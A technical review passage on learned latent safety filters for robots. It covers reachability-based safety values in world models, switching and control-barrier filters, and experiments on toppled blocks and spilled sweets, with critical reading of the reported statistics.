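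The starting states matter because the model's training covers only a small part of the latent space. A vector of 544 randomly chosen numbers would probably not correspond to any observation, and predictions from it would mean little. Starting from an encoded real observation and limiting predictions to 25 steps helps keep them within the part covered by training. For the car, 25 steps are 1.25 seconds, long enough to turn by about 90 degrees.

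The limit doesn't restrict how far ahead V can account for failures, because at the last imagined step the estimate of V for the next state stands in for everything that would follow. Information about a spill can therefore pass from one imagined sequence to another, but it passes slowly. If the first guess is 0.4 for every state before the spill, the first round of updates changes only the estimate for the state immediately before it, the second round reaches one state further back, and so on. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to speed this up for humanoid robots. The method looks a random number of steps ahead, takes the worst margin along the way, and relies less on the current estimate the further it looks. It classified safe and unsafe states more accurately than the one-step method, in simulation and on a real robot. However, it learns how safe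 a given policy is without searching for the safest one, and it doesn't use a world model.

Later work on latent filters applied the same basic procedure more carefully. In their experiments with heat, Kim and colleagues start from five consecutive recorded observations instead of one and have the model predict at most 16 steps ahead, because this makes its predictions more stable. They also found training somewhat unstable, so they reported results from the best version of each filter saved during training, not necessarily the last one. A developer who uses the last version might therefore get worse results than they report.

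### The switching rule

After training, the filter needs little computation. At each step, the world model predicts the latent state ẑ′ that would follow the proposed action, and the filter passes the action if V(ẑ′) exceeds the threshold ε. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over. Predicting one step is enough because V already accounts for what could happen afterwards.

In the textbook version, the filter checks the value of the current state and switches when that value turns negative. Nakamura and colleagues check the predicted next state instead, so the filter can block an action before it carries the robot across the boundary.

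In theory ε could be zero, but a positive threshold allows for numerical errors and system delays, and it offsets part of the error from discounting. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.3, the filter would reject actions that continue towards the doomed bag's spill up to 25 steps in advance, compared with 11 steps for ε = 0. But with ε = 0.3 it would also reject actions that lead to a harmless state with a value of 0.25.

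The filter has to evaluate actions that the fallback policy would never choose, so the rule depends on V being accurate for those actions. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) found in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that a value learned only from the fallback policy's behaviour is inaccurate for the nominal policy's actions. The switching rule tolerates some of this error because it uses only which side of the threshold an action's value falls on, but methods that make small corrections to an action need more precise values.

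### A check against the exact answer

Nobody can compute the true unsafe set for spills, so the learned one can't be checked against it. Nakamura and colleagues therefore first tested the method on a problem with a known answer, in which a simulated car must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m. The car drives at a constant 1 m/s and can go straight or turn left or right at 1.25 radians per second. Its state has only three variables, two for position and one for heading, so a grid can give an essentially exact solution.

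They trained the world model on 2,000 trajectories of random driving, each at most 100 steps of 0.05 seconds. The model received the car's heading and images of the scene, but not the car's position. The simulator labelled the training images according to whether the car was inside the obstacle. For comparison, they trained a second filter with the same learning software but gave it the true state, the true dynamics and the true distance to the obstacle.

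They compared both filters with the exact solution in two ways. First, they checked whether V had the right sign across all positions and headings, and summarised the result with the F1 score, which combines the two kinds of error into one number and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Second, they started the car in 250 states from which the exact controller can avoid the obstacle, and counted how often each fallback policy avoided it too.

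| Filter works from | Unsafe states judged safe (share of all states) | Safe states judged unsafe (share of all states) | F1 score | Starts kept safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.3% | 2.1% | 0.984 | 240 of 250 |
| True state | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.987 | 246 of 250 |

The two filters have almost equal F1 scores but make different errors. About 22% of all states were unsafe. The filter that worked from images missed 1.4% of these, while the one with the true state missed 5%. The image-based filter was more cautious and raised more false alarms, which may be preferable for a safety monitor. The F1 score doesn't show this difference because it weighs both errors equally. It also makes both filters look somewhat better than they are because it treats "safe", the common case, as the class to detect. If "unsafe" is the class to detect, the scores are about 0.95 and 0.96.

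Out of 250 starts, the image-based fallback policy failed in ten where the exact controller would have saved the car, and the policy given the true state failed in four. Those four failures show that the reinforcement learning is imperfect even with perfect information. Nakamura and colleagues attribute the difference of six to the world model, since everything else was the same. That difference is small, and another training run might have widened or closed it.

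The result is good evidence that reachability analysis can work in a learned latent space, since the filter recovered nearly the whole unsafe set from images without receiving the car's position. But the test was easy. The training data covered the car's possible movements well, and each image showed where the car was relative to the obstacle. The filter also only had to predict a short way ahead. A car heading straight for the centre of the obstacle can still turn away until it is about half a metre from the edge, and past that point it crashes in less than a second. The test therefore gives little information about harms that take many steps to develop.

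## Do these filters prevent spills and toppled objects in tests?

Unlike the car problem, the problems of toppling blocks and spilling sweets have no exact solution, so researchers count how often the harm occurs with and without the filter. Nakamura and colleagues ran the first such tests, one in a simulator and one on a real robot arm. The filter reduced the harm in both tests but did not eliminate it.

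### Toppled blocks in a simulator

The simulated test used the task with the green block between two red ones. The nominal policy was a DreamerV3 agent, rewarded for reaching and lifting the green block and penalized when a red block fell. Nakamura and colleagues tried a range of weights for these terms to get a policy that performed well, but it still learned to lift the green block while toppling the red ones.

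The filter used the same world model, which was trained mostly on the policy's own runs. A tenth of each training batch came from 200 demonstrations in which a person operated the arm, sometimes safely and sometimes not.

For comparison, Nakamura and colleagues also built a filter based on SQRL, a reinforcement-learning method from 2020. It uses the same world model and failure classifier, but it learns a risk instead of a safety value. The risk Q estimates the probability that the robot will eventually cause a failure if it takes action a now:

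Q(z, a) = c + (1 − c) γ Q(z′, a′)

Here c is 1 if a failure occurs at the current step and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the next action, which comes from a policy trained to keep the risk low. A failure has a risk of 1, and any other state has the slightly discounted risk of the state that follows. The filter allows an action if its risk is below a threshold. Because the filter had to work with any nominal policy, Nakamura and colleagues trained the risk estimate without information about the task. Their results therefore apply to this adaptation and not necessarily to SQRL as its inventors used it.

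They ran each version from 50 random starting positions of the blocks, which varied by up to 5 cm in each direction.

| Filter | Green block lifted, no red block fell | A red block fell | Green block not lifted, no red block fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

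The latent filter reduced the number of runs with a fallen block from 18 to 10. In the other 40 runs with the filter, the arm lifted the green block. The safety value probably helped by giving an early warning, as it did in the replayed sequence.

The stricter SQRL filter did almost as well on safety, with 11 fallen blocks, but it left 35 of the 50 tasks unfinished. A filter that freezes the arm will topple very little, so a low violation rate means little without the completion rate.

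A plausible reason for SQRL's sensitivity to its threshold is that a risk estimate has no natural cutoff, whereas a safety value of zero marks the edge of the unsafe set. If the learned risk were 0.05 too high everywhere, a threshold of 0.1 would still let harmless actions through, but a threshold of 0.05 would block all of them. Nakamura and colleagues describe their latent filter as less sensitive to such settings, but the comparison doesn't test that claim because it includes only one threshold for their filter, 0.4.

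Fifty runs are also too few to measure the improvement in safety precisely. If the filter had no effect, a gap at least as wide as 18 versus 10 would still occur in about 12% of such experiments, assuming the runs were independent. The latent filter left no tasks unfinished, while the stricter SQRL filter left 35, a difference far too large to be chance.

In some of the runs where a block still fell, the filter had let an unsafe action through. On the project's website, Nakamura and colleagues attribute this to the world model, which sometimes mispredicted the consequences of an action.

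### Spilled sweets on a real arm

The second test used a Franka Research 3, an arm with seven joints, and an open bag of Skittles on a table. One camera recorded the scene and another was on the robot's wrist. The world model's training data included the random motions and 150 spills mentioned earlier, plus 150 recordings in which the arm picked up the bag without a spill. Nakamura and colleagues used the resulting filter with a human operator and with two learned policies.

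The operator moved the arm with a virtual-reality controller and could handle the bag in any way. Without the filter, a sharp upward pull on the closed end emptied sweets onto the table. With the filter on, the fallback policy overrode the same pull and the sweets stayed in. When the operator swung the bag from side to side by its closed end, the filter slowed the motion but allowed it. When the operator lifted the bag by its open end, the filter did not intervene. This shows that the filter distinguishes between motions rather than reacting only to the sight of a bag. However, these were demonstrations, with no counts of how often the filter succeeded or failed.

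The counts come from the two learned policies. Both were diffusion policies, networks that imitate demonstrations by turning random noise into actions in a series of small corrections. The strong policy learned from 100 demonstrations in which a person gripped the bag in the middle and lifted it without spilling. The weak policy learned from 100 demonstrations in which the person lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed from the inside so that nothing fell out. It therefore learned a motion that was harmless in all its training data but would empty an open bag, which gave the experimenters a repeatable failure.

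Nakamura and colleagues recorded 15 runs of each policy with the filter and 15 without, leaving out runs in which the gripper missed the bag. A run counted as a failure if even one sweet fell out. The weak policy spilled in 73.4% of runs without the filter and 26.4% with it, which they report as a 63.6% reduction. With 15 runs each, these rates must correspond to 11 spills and 4 spills. Their discussion gives the count of 4, but the count of 11 is inferred. It fits the reported reduction, since going from 11 to 4 is a 63.6% drop, while the printed rates would give 64.0%.

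The filter also made spills much smaller. The weak policy alone often lost about 85% of the bag, but with the filter, three of the four spills were a single sweet and the worst was 24% of the bag. The filter therefore helped more than the failure rate alone shows, even though the yes-or-no labels gave the fallback policy little incentive to keep spills small.

The strong policy spilled one sweet in one of its 15 runs, both with and without the filter. So the filter did not make a good policy worse, although the spill count doesn't show how often the filter intervened.

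With so few runs, the size of the benefit is uncertain. Four failures in 15 filtered runs are compatible with a true failure rate of 8% to 55%, and 11 failures in 15 unfiltered runs with a rate of 45% to 92%. If the filter did nothing, a difference this large would occur only about 3% of the time, so the filter very probably helped in this setting. The experiment measured only spills and their size, not how often the filtered weak policy still got the bag off the table, so we can't weigh the benefit against any loss in task success.

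Nakamura and colleagues attribute a large part of the remaining failures to the sweets' position being hidden inside the bag. Usually one or two sweets fall out. They also show a more severe spill, which happened when neither camera could see the bag's open end. Kim and colleagues later isolated the effect of this kind of hidden information in their wax experiment.

### New bags

Nakamura and colleagues also tested the filter in conditions it had not been trained on. They replayed a recorded lift known to cause a spill, with the bag starting in the same position, to see whether the filter would stop it. They tried two other varieties of Skittles, in green and purple bags, and the original red bag on a black cloth instead of the wooden table. In all three cases, the filter took over much as before and no sweets fell out.

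Then they tried three varieties of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer and more papery and whose contents differ in weight. The Classic and Peanut bags both spilled. With the Classic bag, the filter started to override the recording before the spill but could not prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues report that the filter let the arm lift all three bags, but they do not say whether the third, Peanut Butter, spilled.

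Their explanation, which they offer as a hypothesis, depends on the two parts of the world model. The encoder, DINOv2, gives bags of different colours similar features. In a visualisation of the three main directions in which the features vary, the bags in all the test scenes look alike. The transition model was trained only on recordings of one kind of bag. A purple Skittles bag has similar features to the red one and moves like it, so the predictions stay correct. An M&M's bag also has similar features but moves differently, and the model predicts the motion of a Skittles bag. Measuring the transition model's prediction errors on the M&M's bags could test this hypothesis.

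If the hypothesis is right, better image features alone will not solve the problem, and they could hide it by making a new object look like a known one. The filter would need recordings of stiff bags, or a way to detect when its predictions stop matching the camera images.

Gaps in the data can also make a filter too cautious. In a variant of the car experiment, Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model only on driving straight and turning left. The resulting filter classified states as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right. In the M&M's test, the missing data concerned a danger rather than an escape, and the filter let the robot go ahead.

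### Larger and independent trials

The largest test of the method comes from the same laboratory. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) simulated a robot arm that has to pull the middle block from a stack of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 runs of the nominal policy, and the tests covered 1,000 random starts. The unfiltered policy failed in 41% of the tests. The latent filter reduced failures to 30% while overriding about 7% of the actions. Only 1% of the tasks were left unfinished, with or without the filter.

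This is better evidence than the red-block test because it used 1,000 starts, which makes each failure rate accurate to about 3 percentage points. It also suggests a smaller benefit, since the filter prevented about a quarter of the failures, compared with 44% in the red-block test. Seo and colleagues developed a version that also avoids predictions unlike the training data. It reduced failures further, to 20%, but overrode 38% of the actions and left 8% of the tasks unfinished.

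They also used an existing method, CQL, to train a filter that learns the same kind of safety value directly from the recordings, without imagined sequences. Its failure rate was 33%, which differs from the latent filter's by 3 points. Even with 1,000 starts, that difference could easily be chance, so this test provides little evidence that training on imagined sequences made the filter safer.

*When World Models Lie*, from a Stanford group, retrained the original latent filter for other tasks as a baseline for its own method. On a real arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, the filter rescued a significant number of recorded failures under the conditions it was trained for, but very few when the tomato was suddenly jerked. This is the closest thing to an independent replication, and it found the same benefit and weakness as the original results.

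Other independent work suggests that filters can reduce task performance much more than they did in the block experiments. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, from Washington University in St. Louis, uses the same kind of safety value but learns it from the internal features of a large robot policy, with no world model. In the Safe Grab task, the unfiltered controller always completed the task but collided with a forbidden object in 76% of 50 scenes. The image-based filters prevented some of these collisions but reduced task success to 40–54%. In the Safe Wipe task, the share of dirt the robot wiped away fell from 62% to about 6%.

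Poor vision only partly explains the lower success rates. Filters given the exact positions of all objects still reduced success to 60–62% in Safe Grab and to 15% or less in Safe Wipe. The nominal controller ignored the forbidden objects, so the filter may have kept blocking it when it had no alternative plan. In the red-block task, by contrast, small corrections may have been enough for the policy to continue the task.

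*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) examined whether learned models can tell safe actions from unsafe ones available at the same moment. This single-author study tested vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, entirely in simulation. At each decision, the policy proposes a sequence of ten actions. If that sequence would cause harm, the filter draws 15 others from the policy and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations. If all of them are unsafe, it also considers two fallback motions, a lift and a lift away from the nearest object.

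This worked well with an exact copy of the simulator in place of a world model. On one benchmark, the share of episodes without a violation rose from 70.5% to 94.0% across 200 pairs of runs, while task success fell from 88% to 83%. It did not work with a learned world model built on DINOv2, like the one in the Skittles experiment. Given one safe and one unsafe proposal at the same moment, the learned model rated the safe one as safer about 45% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

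Bolla also trained several networks to predict harm directly. They recognised dangerous situations fairly well, but a network that wasn't given the proposed action did just as well. Their scores therefore reflected how dangerous the situation was and gave little indication of which action would make it worse. The same caution applies to the F1 scores from the car experiment, which also measured judgements about states.

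This does not show that latent filters can't work. Bolla's definition of harm included moving a bystander object by more than 5 mm, and the DINOv2 model located objects only to within about 3.5 mm. A toppled block is much easier to predict than a displacement that small. The training data also contained few situations in which some proposals were safe and others were not. A filter that switches to a fallback policy does not have to rank 16 proposals, but it does need to compare the proposed action reliably with the fallback. With the exact simulator, trying only the two fallback motions whenever the proposed sequence looked unsafe came within 0.8 points of the full improvement on one benchmark and 3.5 points on another.

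### Training the policy to avoid harm

An alternative to a filter is to train the policy itself to avoid harm by adding a penalty, as in the red-block task, but the right size of penalty is hard to guess. Suppose that lifting the green block earns 10 points. A bold policy always lifts it but topples a red block 36% of the time. A cautious policy never topples anything but succeeds only 60% of the time, so it averages 6 points. With a penalty of 10 points, the bold policy averages 10 − 3.6 = 6.4 points, more than the cautious one. With a penalty of 12, it averages only 5.7. This small change in the penalty reverses which policy scores higher, and the developer sees the effect on behaviour only after training.

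Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the penalty with a budget. The developer chooses a limit b on the average cost, for example 0.1 toppled blocks per run, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest reward within that limit. The usual method solves

max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0 of: J_R − λ (J_C − b)

where J_R is the expected reward and J_C the expected cost. The number λ acts as a penalty that the algorithm adjusts by itself. As long as the policy exceeds the budget, λ rises, and when the policy is under budget, λ falls. In the example, the bold policy's cost of 0.36 exceeds the budget of 0.1, so λ would climb past 11.1, the point at which caution pays better.

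*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) added this method to the Dreamer world model by training the model to predict costs as well as rewards. Before each action, the agent imagines many action sequences, estimates the cost of each over a whole episode and keeps those within the budget. It prefers the ones with the highest predicted reward, but if too few are within the budget, it ranks all the sequences by lowest cost instead. It then samples new sequences around the best ones, repeats this several times and carries out the first action of the result. Because this planning is slow, a second version trains a policy in advance on imagined sequences of 15 steps. Huang and colleagues report nearly zero cost on Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated test tasks, including tasks where the agent has only images. Earlier methods with budgets close to zero had often broken the constraint or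 failed to complete the task.

A budget is a weaker requirement than a safety filter's. It limits the average over many runs, so a limit of 0.1 permits one toppled block in every ten runs, whereas the safety value concerns the worst thing that will happen in the current run. SafeDreamer also learns by acting in its environment, adjusting λ according to the costs it incurs there. This is harmless in a simulator, but a real robot would break things while it learned. The latent filter avoids this by training inside the frozen world model.

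Two methods from 2021 were direct predecessors of latent filters. Latent shielding used a world model's imagined futures to steer a learning agent away from actions with unsafe outcomes. LS3, or latent space safe sets, learned its constraints by training a classifier on latent states, an idea Nakamura and colleagues adopted. But they point out that LS3 optimises safety and the task together, so its safe policy can't be reused for other tasks, and that it needs further interaction with the real environment.

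Since 2025, much of the work on keeping robots safe with world models has moved to separate filters based on reachability analysis, including the variants that Seo and colleagues and the Stanford group developed. Work on constrained reinforcement learning has also continued. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) applies it to autonomous driving and trains in a DreamerV3 world model using only recorded data, which avoids causing accidents during training. It gets safety guidance from a vision-language model, and it is uncertain how far such a model's judgement can be trusted. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* tested eleven vision-language models on 500 images of robot manipulation. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95.2% of the harmless scenes but only 56.4% of the failures. The driving task is different, but missing nearly half of the failures would be a serious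 flaw in any source of safety labels.

The same researchers found that written instructions about what to avoid, though they would take even less work, can have little effect on the actions of current vision-language-action policies. This may be because the training data rarely pairs a safety instruction with the matching behaviour.

### What a separate filter costs and saves

The main advantage of a filter is that it can be reused with different policies. A penalty or a budget shapes a single policy, and a new policy has to learn the constraint again. The Skittles filter worked with a human and two learned policies without retraining. That experiment is the best evidence for reuse, because the world model and the policies learned from separate data. Both block experiments are weaker evidence, because their world models learned mostly or entirely from data from the policy that the filter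 later supervised.

Reuse is also limited because a filter is tied to one definition of harm and to the objects in its data, as the M&M's test showed. Newer designs relax some of these limits. Agrawal and colleagues let the user change the constraint with an image, and *CrossSafe* (2026) trains a single safety value function for robots with different bodies. Both still need a world model that correctly predicts how the objects at hand will move.

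One can also combine the two approaches by using the safety labels to train the world model, so that the latent state retains what matters for safety. SafeDreamer does this, as do Seo and colleagues. Mootz and colleagues compared this design with a classifier on top of an unchanged world model and with a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels. In their simulated navigation task, with the same permitted miss rate for all three, the separate encoder refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. This result favours learning safety separately from the task, though it comes from a single task with a fixed planner.

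The disadvantage of this separation is that the nominal policy learns nothing from the filter's interventions. A policy trained with the constraint can choose a different route from the start, but a filtered policy heads for the danger, gets pushed back, and then has to continue from a position that may be unlike anything in its demonstrations. The Stanford group says this is why its filtered robot left more tasks unfinished when the world model's predictions were inaccurate. The abrupt switch to the fallback policy causes part of the problem. In their work on latent control barrier functions, Nakamura and colleagues report that smoothly correcting the proposed action instead doubled the task completion rate.

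## How can a barrier function correct an action instead of replacing it?

A switching filter intervenes only when little safety margin remains, and it replaces the nominal action entirely with one from a fallback policy that ignores the task. The nominal policy may then be unable to resume, so a robot might avoid spilling a bag's contents but never lift the bag.

Control barrier functions let a safety filter intervene earlier and make smaller changes than one that replaces the action. Control theorists introduced them in 2014 for adaptive cruise control, in which a car has to keep a safe distance from the one ahead.

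### The barrier rule

A control barrier function h gives each latent state a number, positive on safe states. From a latent state z, the filter permits an action only if the next latent state z′ satisfies

h(z′) ≥ (1 − κ) h(z)

The barrier rate κ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the largest share of h the robot may lose in one step. Among the actions that stay within this limit, the filter picks the one closest to the nominal policy's proposal. If the proposal is already within the limit, the filter leaves it unchanged.

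Suppose h is 0.5, κ is 0.2, and an action a gives a next value of 0.5 − 0.4a. The nominal policy proposes a = 1, which would lower h to 0.1. The rule requires the next value to be at least 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the filter reduces the action to 0.25. The table continues the example with the nominal policy still proposing a = 1, and compares this filter with a switching filter that has a threshold of zero and a fallback policy that takes a = −1.

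| Step | Switching filter: action | h afterwards | Barrier filter: action | h afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The switching filter jerks the robot back and forth, while the barrier filter lets it approach the edge more and more slowly without reaching it. With κ = 1, the rule only prevents h from becoming negative, so the barrier filter would also let the first action through. With κ close to 0, the rule prevents almost any decrease in h, so the robot can hardly approach anything fragile.

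The rule protects the robot only if, in every state where h is positive, at least one available action satisfies it. The cart's distance to the wall doesn't meet this requirement, even though it is positive in every safe state. If the cart is 0.25 m from the wall and moving toward it at 1.4 m/s, with κ = 0.2 and a check every tenth of a second, the rule requires a distance of at least 0.2 m at the next check, but even full braking leaves only 0.12 m.

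An exact, undiscounted safety value V is a valid barrier function for any κ. By the safety Bellman equation, V(z) is never higher than the V(z′) that the best action leads to, so the fallback policy's action never lowers V. Changing only the rule that picks the action might therefore seem enough to turn any latent safety filter into a barrier filter.

### Why the usual safety value makes a poor barrier

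*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura and colleagues) shows that this doesn't work with a safety value learned in the usual way. One reason is that the classifier supplying the margin uses yes-or-no labels and a tanh function, so it scores most safe states close to 1, and nearly all the change happens in a thin layer around the failure set. The safety value has the same shape. Suppose it goes from 0.98 to 0.97, 0.95 and then −0.9 over three steps. With κ = 0.2, the rule passes every action except the last, and by then a small correction may not be enough, so the filter is back to switching between passing an action and replacing it.

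They illustrate this with a simulated car, using a perfect model and a value computed by a numerical solver rather than learned. With a classifier as the margin, all the steering actions they sampled had similarly high values. With a smooth margin, about half of them scored as less safe, which gives the filter a basis for choosing.

They also prove a bound. Let L_l be the steepest slope of the margin function, L_V the steepest slope of the discounted safety value, and L_f the largest factor by which one step can drive two nearby states apart. If γL_f is below 1, then

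L_V ≤ L_l × max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f)}

The theorem thus guarantees that a gentle margin gives a fairly gentle value only if L_f is small enough. With γ = 0.995, as in Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, L_f must be below about 1.005. At L_f = 1, the value is no steeper than the margin, but at L_f = 1.004 it may be nearly five times as steep. Nearby states of a block about to tip separate much faster than that, so the bound doesn't cover the moments that matter most. The researchers acknowledge that the assumptions may fail in a latent space or give weak bounds where objects make contact, and they use the theorem to motivate smoothing the margin. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that a steep margin always produces a steep value, although the car example shows that it can.

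The other reason is that the value network learns only from the fallback policy's behaviour. With the bag of sweets, that policy may never grasp the bag, so the network has little data for evaluating actions such as dragging or lifting it, and a barrier filter has to compare those actions.

### Training a value that works as a barrier

To smooth the margin, Nakamura and colleagues keep the same labels but use a different loss with three parts. The first part pushes the average scores of safe and failed states apart, and the second is the slope penalty described earlier. Adding the same constant to every score changes neither of these, so a third part is needed to set where zero lies. This is the old hinge loss with its required margin m set to 0.

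Across 100 unfiltered runs of the simulated car, the largest single-step change in the margin averaged 1.2 with the old loss and 0.17 with the new one. The new classifier was at least as accurate, with an F1 score of 0.991 compared with 0.981 for the old one.

The nominal policy drives half of the imagined sequences, to improve the value function for task-related actions. The sequences last only 8 steps because the world model's predictions deteriorate over longer ones. Since the nominal policy is part of the filter's training, a new policy that behaves differently may need a new value function, which would make the filter less reusable. The experiments don't measure this drawback.

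A world model provides no formula for the nearest permitted action, so the filter searches by sampling. The barrier h is the safety value minus the threshold ε. On the real arm, the filter generates 7,600 candidates, mostly blends of the nominal policy's action, the fallback policy's action and no movement. It discards those that violate the rule and executes the remaining candidate closest to the nominal policy's action, or uses the fallback policy if none remains. The value network takes the latent state and the candidate action as inputs, so the world model doesn't have to predict each candidate's outcome. The search takes about 10 milliseconds. Running the world model on ten candidates took 41 milliseconds, and with 50 candidates the graphics card ran out of memory.

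### Results against switching

The simulated car drives at constant speed towards a goal behind two round obstacles. It can turn at up to 2 radians per second in either direction. The nominal policy learned from demonstrations, some of them unsafe, and without a filter only 41% of its runs avoided collisions. Nakamura and colleagues ran each filter 100 times and measured how much it changed the turning rate whenever it intervened.

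| Margin | Filter | Average correction (rad/s) | Runs without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old loss | Switching | 1.5 | 97% |
| Old loss | Barrier | 1.3 | 97% |
| Smooth | Switching | 2.0 | 100% |
| Smooth | Barrier | 1.1 | 100% |

They report that the barrier filter reduced the average correction by 45%, from 2.0 to 1.1. But smoothing the margin had raised the switching filter's average correction from 1.5 to 2.0, and the reduction from the original 1.5 is 27%. The average also covers only the steps at which the filter intervened. A barrier filter tends to intervene earlier and perhaps more often, so the total correction could have fallen by less. In a further test, lowering κ from 0.3 to 0.05 reduced the average correction from 1.3 to 1.1 with the smooth margin but left it at 1.3 with the old one. A developer can only tune the filter through κ if the value changes gradually.

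The hardware experiment used a Franka arm and an open bag of Skittles again. The nominal diffusion policy learned from 215 demonstrations, which deliberately included both spill-prone grasps at the closed end and safe grasps at the open end. There were three starting positions, one in which the policy always spilled, one in which it never did, and one in which it did either, with 20 runs from each. The reported percentages correspond to these counts out of 60:

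| Filter | Spilled | Bag not lifted | Lifted without a spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 0 | 23 |
| Switching, smooth margin | 0 | 37 | 23 |
| Barrier, old loss | 0 | 37 | 23 |
| Barrier, smooth margin | 0 | 12 | 48 |

With the switching filter, every run that would have spilled stalled instead, so it completed no more tasks than the unfiltered policy. The barrier filter with the old loss did no better, which supports the argument about steep margins. With the smooth margin, the barrier filter completed 48 of 60 tasks. Excluding the harmless starting position, where every version succeeded, it completed 28 of 40 tasks and the switching filter completed 3, a difference far too large to be chance. There were no spills in the 60 runs with each filter, which is compatible with a true spill rate of up to about 5%.

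The improvement probably depends on the nominal policy. This one had learned a safe way to grasp the bag, so a small push away from the closed end could lead it to that grasp. A policy that had only learned to grip the closed end might have stalled under either filter. Even with this policy, the barrier filter left 12 of the 20 runs from the mixed starting position unfinished, which Nakamura and colleagues attribute to the filter sometimes pushing the policy into situations unlike its demonstrations.

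In a separate test, the arm started with the bag held by its closed end and replayed a dangerous diagonal lift ten times per filter. Without a filter, it always spilled the contents. The switching filter hardly let the bag move. The barrier filter blocked the upward part of the motion and let the arm slide the bag along the table. With a value function trained without the nominal policy's actions, the barrier filter moved the arm erratically and spilled in 20% of the trials.

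### Other ways to learn a latent barrier

Several other groups have learned barrier functions on latent states, using different labels and assumptions about the dynamics. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (*In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, 2023) built what they describe as the first barrier-based filter in a learned latent space and used it to keep a robot close to its training data. Anand and Kolathaya (*Safety Certification in the Latent space using Control Barrier Functions*, 2025) trained a barrier and a controller together on top of a world model. Ravula and Ramesh (*Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, 2026) used a barrier to steer a robot arm's motion planner around obstacles.

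| Design | Learned parts | Labels | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety value as barrier | Margin, safety value and fallback policy, on a frozen world model | "Safe" or "failed" for recorded images | Any form the world model can learn |
| In-distribution barrier | Encoder, dynamics model and barrier | Safe demonstrations only | Rate of change linear in the action |
| Barrier with its own controller | Barrier and controller, on a frozen world model | Some safe and some unsafe examples, the rest unlabelled | Any form the world model can learn |
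| Planning barrier | Barrier, on an encoding of the arm's pose | Collisions computed by a geometric simulator | The planner's own steps |

**In-distribution barriers** can be trained without recording spills or crashes. Castañeda and colleagues use only safe demonstrations and generate the negative examples artificially. A network first learns which actions the demonstrators tend to take in each state. The method then samples random actions, keeps those the network rates as improbable, and uses the dynamics model to predict the state one step after each. The barrier is trained to be negative at these predicted states and positive at the demonstrated ones. The loss also adds a penalty whenever a demonstrated action breaks the barrier rule, so that the filter still allows the demonstrators' behaviour.

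In the dynamics model, the latent state's rate of change is linear in the action, so finding the nearest permitted action is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem with fast solvers. Processing an image and finding the action together take less than 5 milliseconds.

The tests used two simulations, with 20 runs each and nominal controllers that had no information about obstacles. In a room with a square obstacle in the middle, the filter reduced the share of time the robot spent in collision or outside the room from 46.7% to 0.3%. In a driving task with a camera on the car, it reduced the share of time in contact with a wall from 81.0% to 1.6%. At its strictest setting, a simpler filter that allowed only actions the demonstrators were likely to take reduced these shares to 2.5% and 8.8%, and it changed the controller's actions 1.7 times as much as the first filter in the room and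 2.7 times as much on the road.

The disadvantage is that the filter treats anything unfamiliar as dangerous. That suits a corridor, where the demonstrations can cover most of the places a car should go, but it would keep a robot that handles household objects from making many harmless movements that nobody had demonstrated. The method also has no labels for unsafe states, so it relies on the demonstrator to avoid states from which failure is already unavoidable. Castañeda and colleagues point out that training enforces the barrier conditions only at the data points, so there is no theoretical guarantee that the robot will stay near its data.

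**Training a controller with the barrier** builds the correction into the policy. Anand and Kolathaya first trained a DINOv2-based world model on 50,000 steps of random actions, then recorded about 250 trajectories for the barrier and the controller. In their pendulum task, the safe examples were states within 15 degrees of upright with little speed, and the unsafe ones were more than 90 degrees away or fast. States in between had no label. The barrier learned to separate the labelled groups, and the controller learned to imitate a simple reference controller while paying a penalty whenever its predicted next state had a worse barrier value than the present one. This is the barrier rule with κ = 0, although only as a penalty during training. (Their barrier has the opposite sign, so lower is safer.)

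The resulting controller needs no search at run time, but it can't act as a filter for another policy. Its training also requires that failure still be avoidable from every state labelled "safe". Nakamura and colleagues criticise this requirement because such a set of states is difficult to find in practice, and their own method needs labels only for failures that have already happened. Anand and Kolathaya plot results for their pendulum and a simulated car without giving success rates, and they state that their method provides no formal guarantee. Their work is a proof of concept and doesn't show how well the approach would do on a task like the bag.

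**Planning barriers** apply the rule to a planner's steps instead of a robot's movements. Ravula and Ramesh encode an arm's seven joint angles and gripper position as a latent state of seven numbers, without using camera images. The planner moves this state towards the goal in small steps and decodes the state at each step into an arm pose. They train the barrier on poses that a simulator has labelled as colliding or free, and on steps from a planner that ignores obstacles.

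When a proposed step breaks the rule, the correction moves the latent state in the direction in which h rises fastest. The size of the move is the shortfall divided by the slope. In the worked example, where the action is the planner's step, the shortfall is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 and the slope is 0.4, so the correction is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, which reduces the action from 1 to 0.25. The formula is exact here because h is linear, but it is an approximation when h is curved.

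This work also contains the clearest measurements of κ. Each row of the table covers 500 planning problems with one fixed obstacle, and a plan succeeds only if it reaches the goal without a collision.

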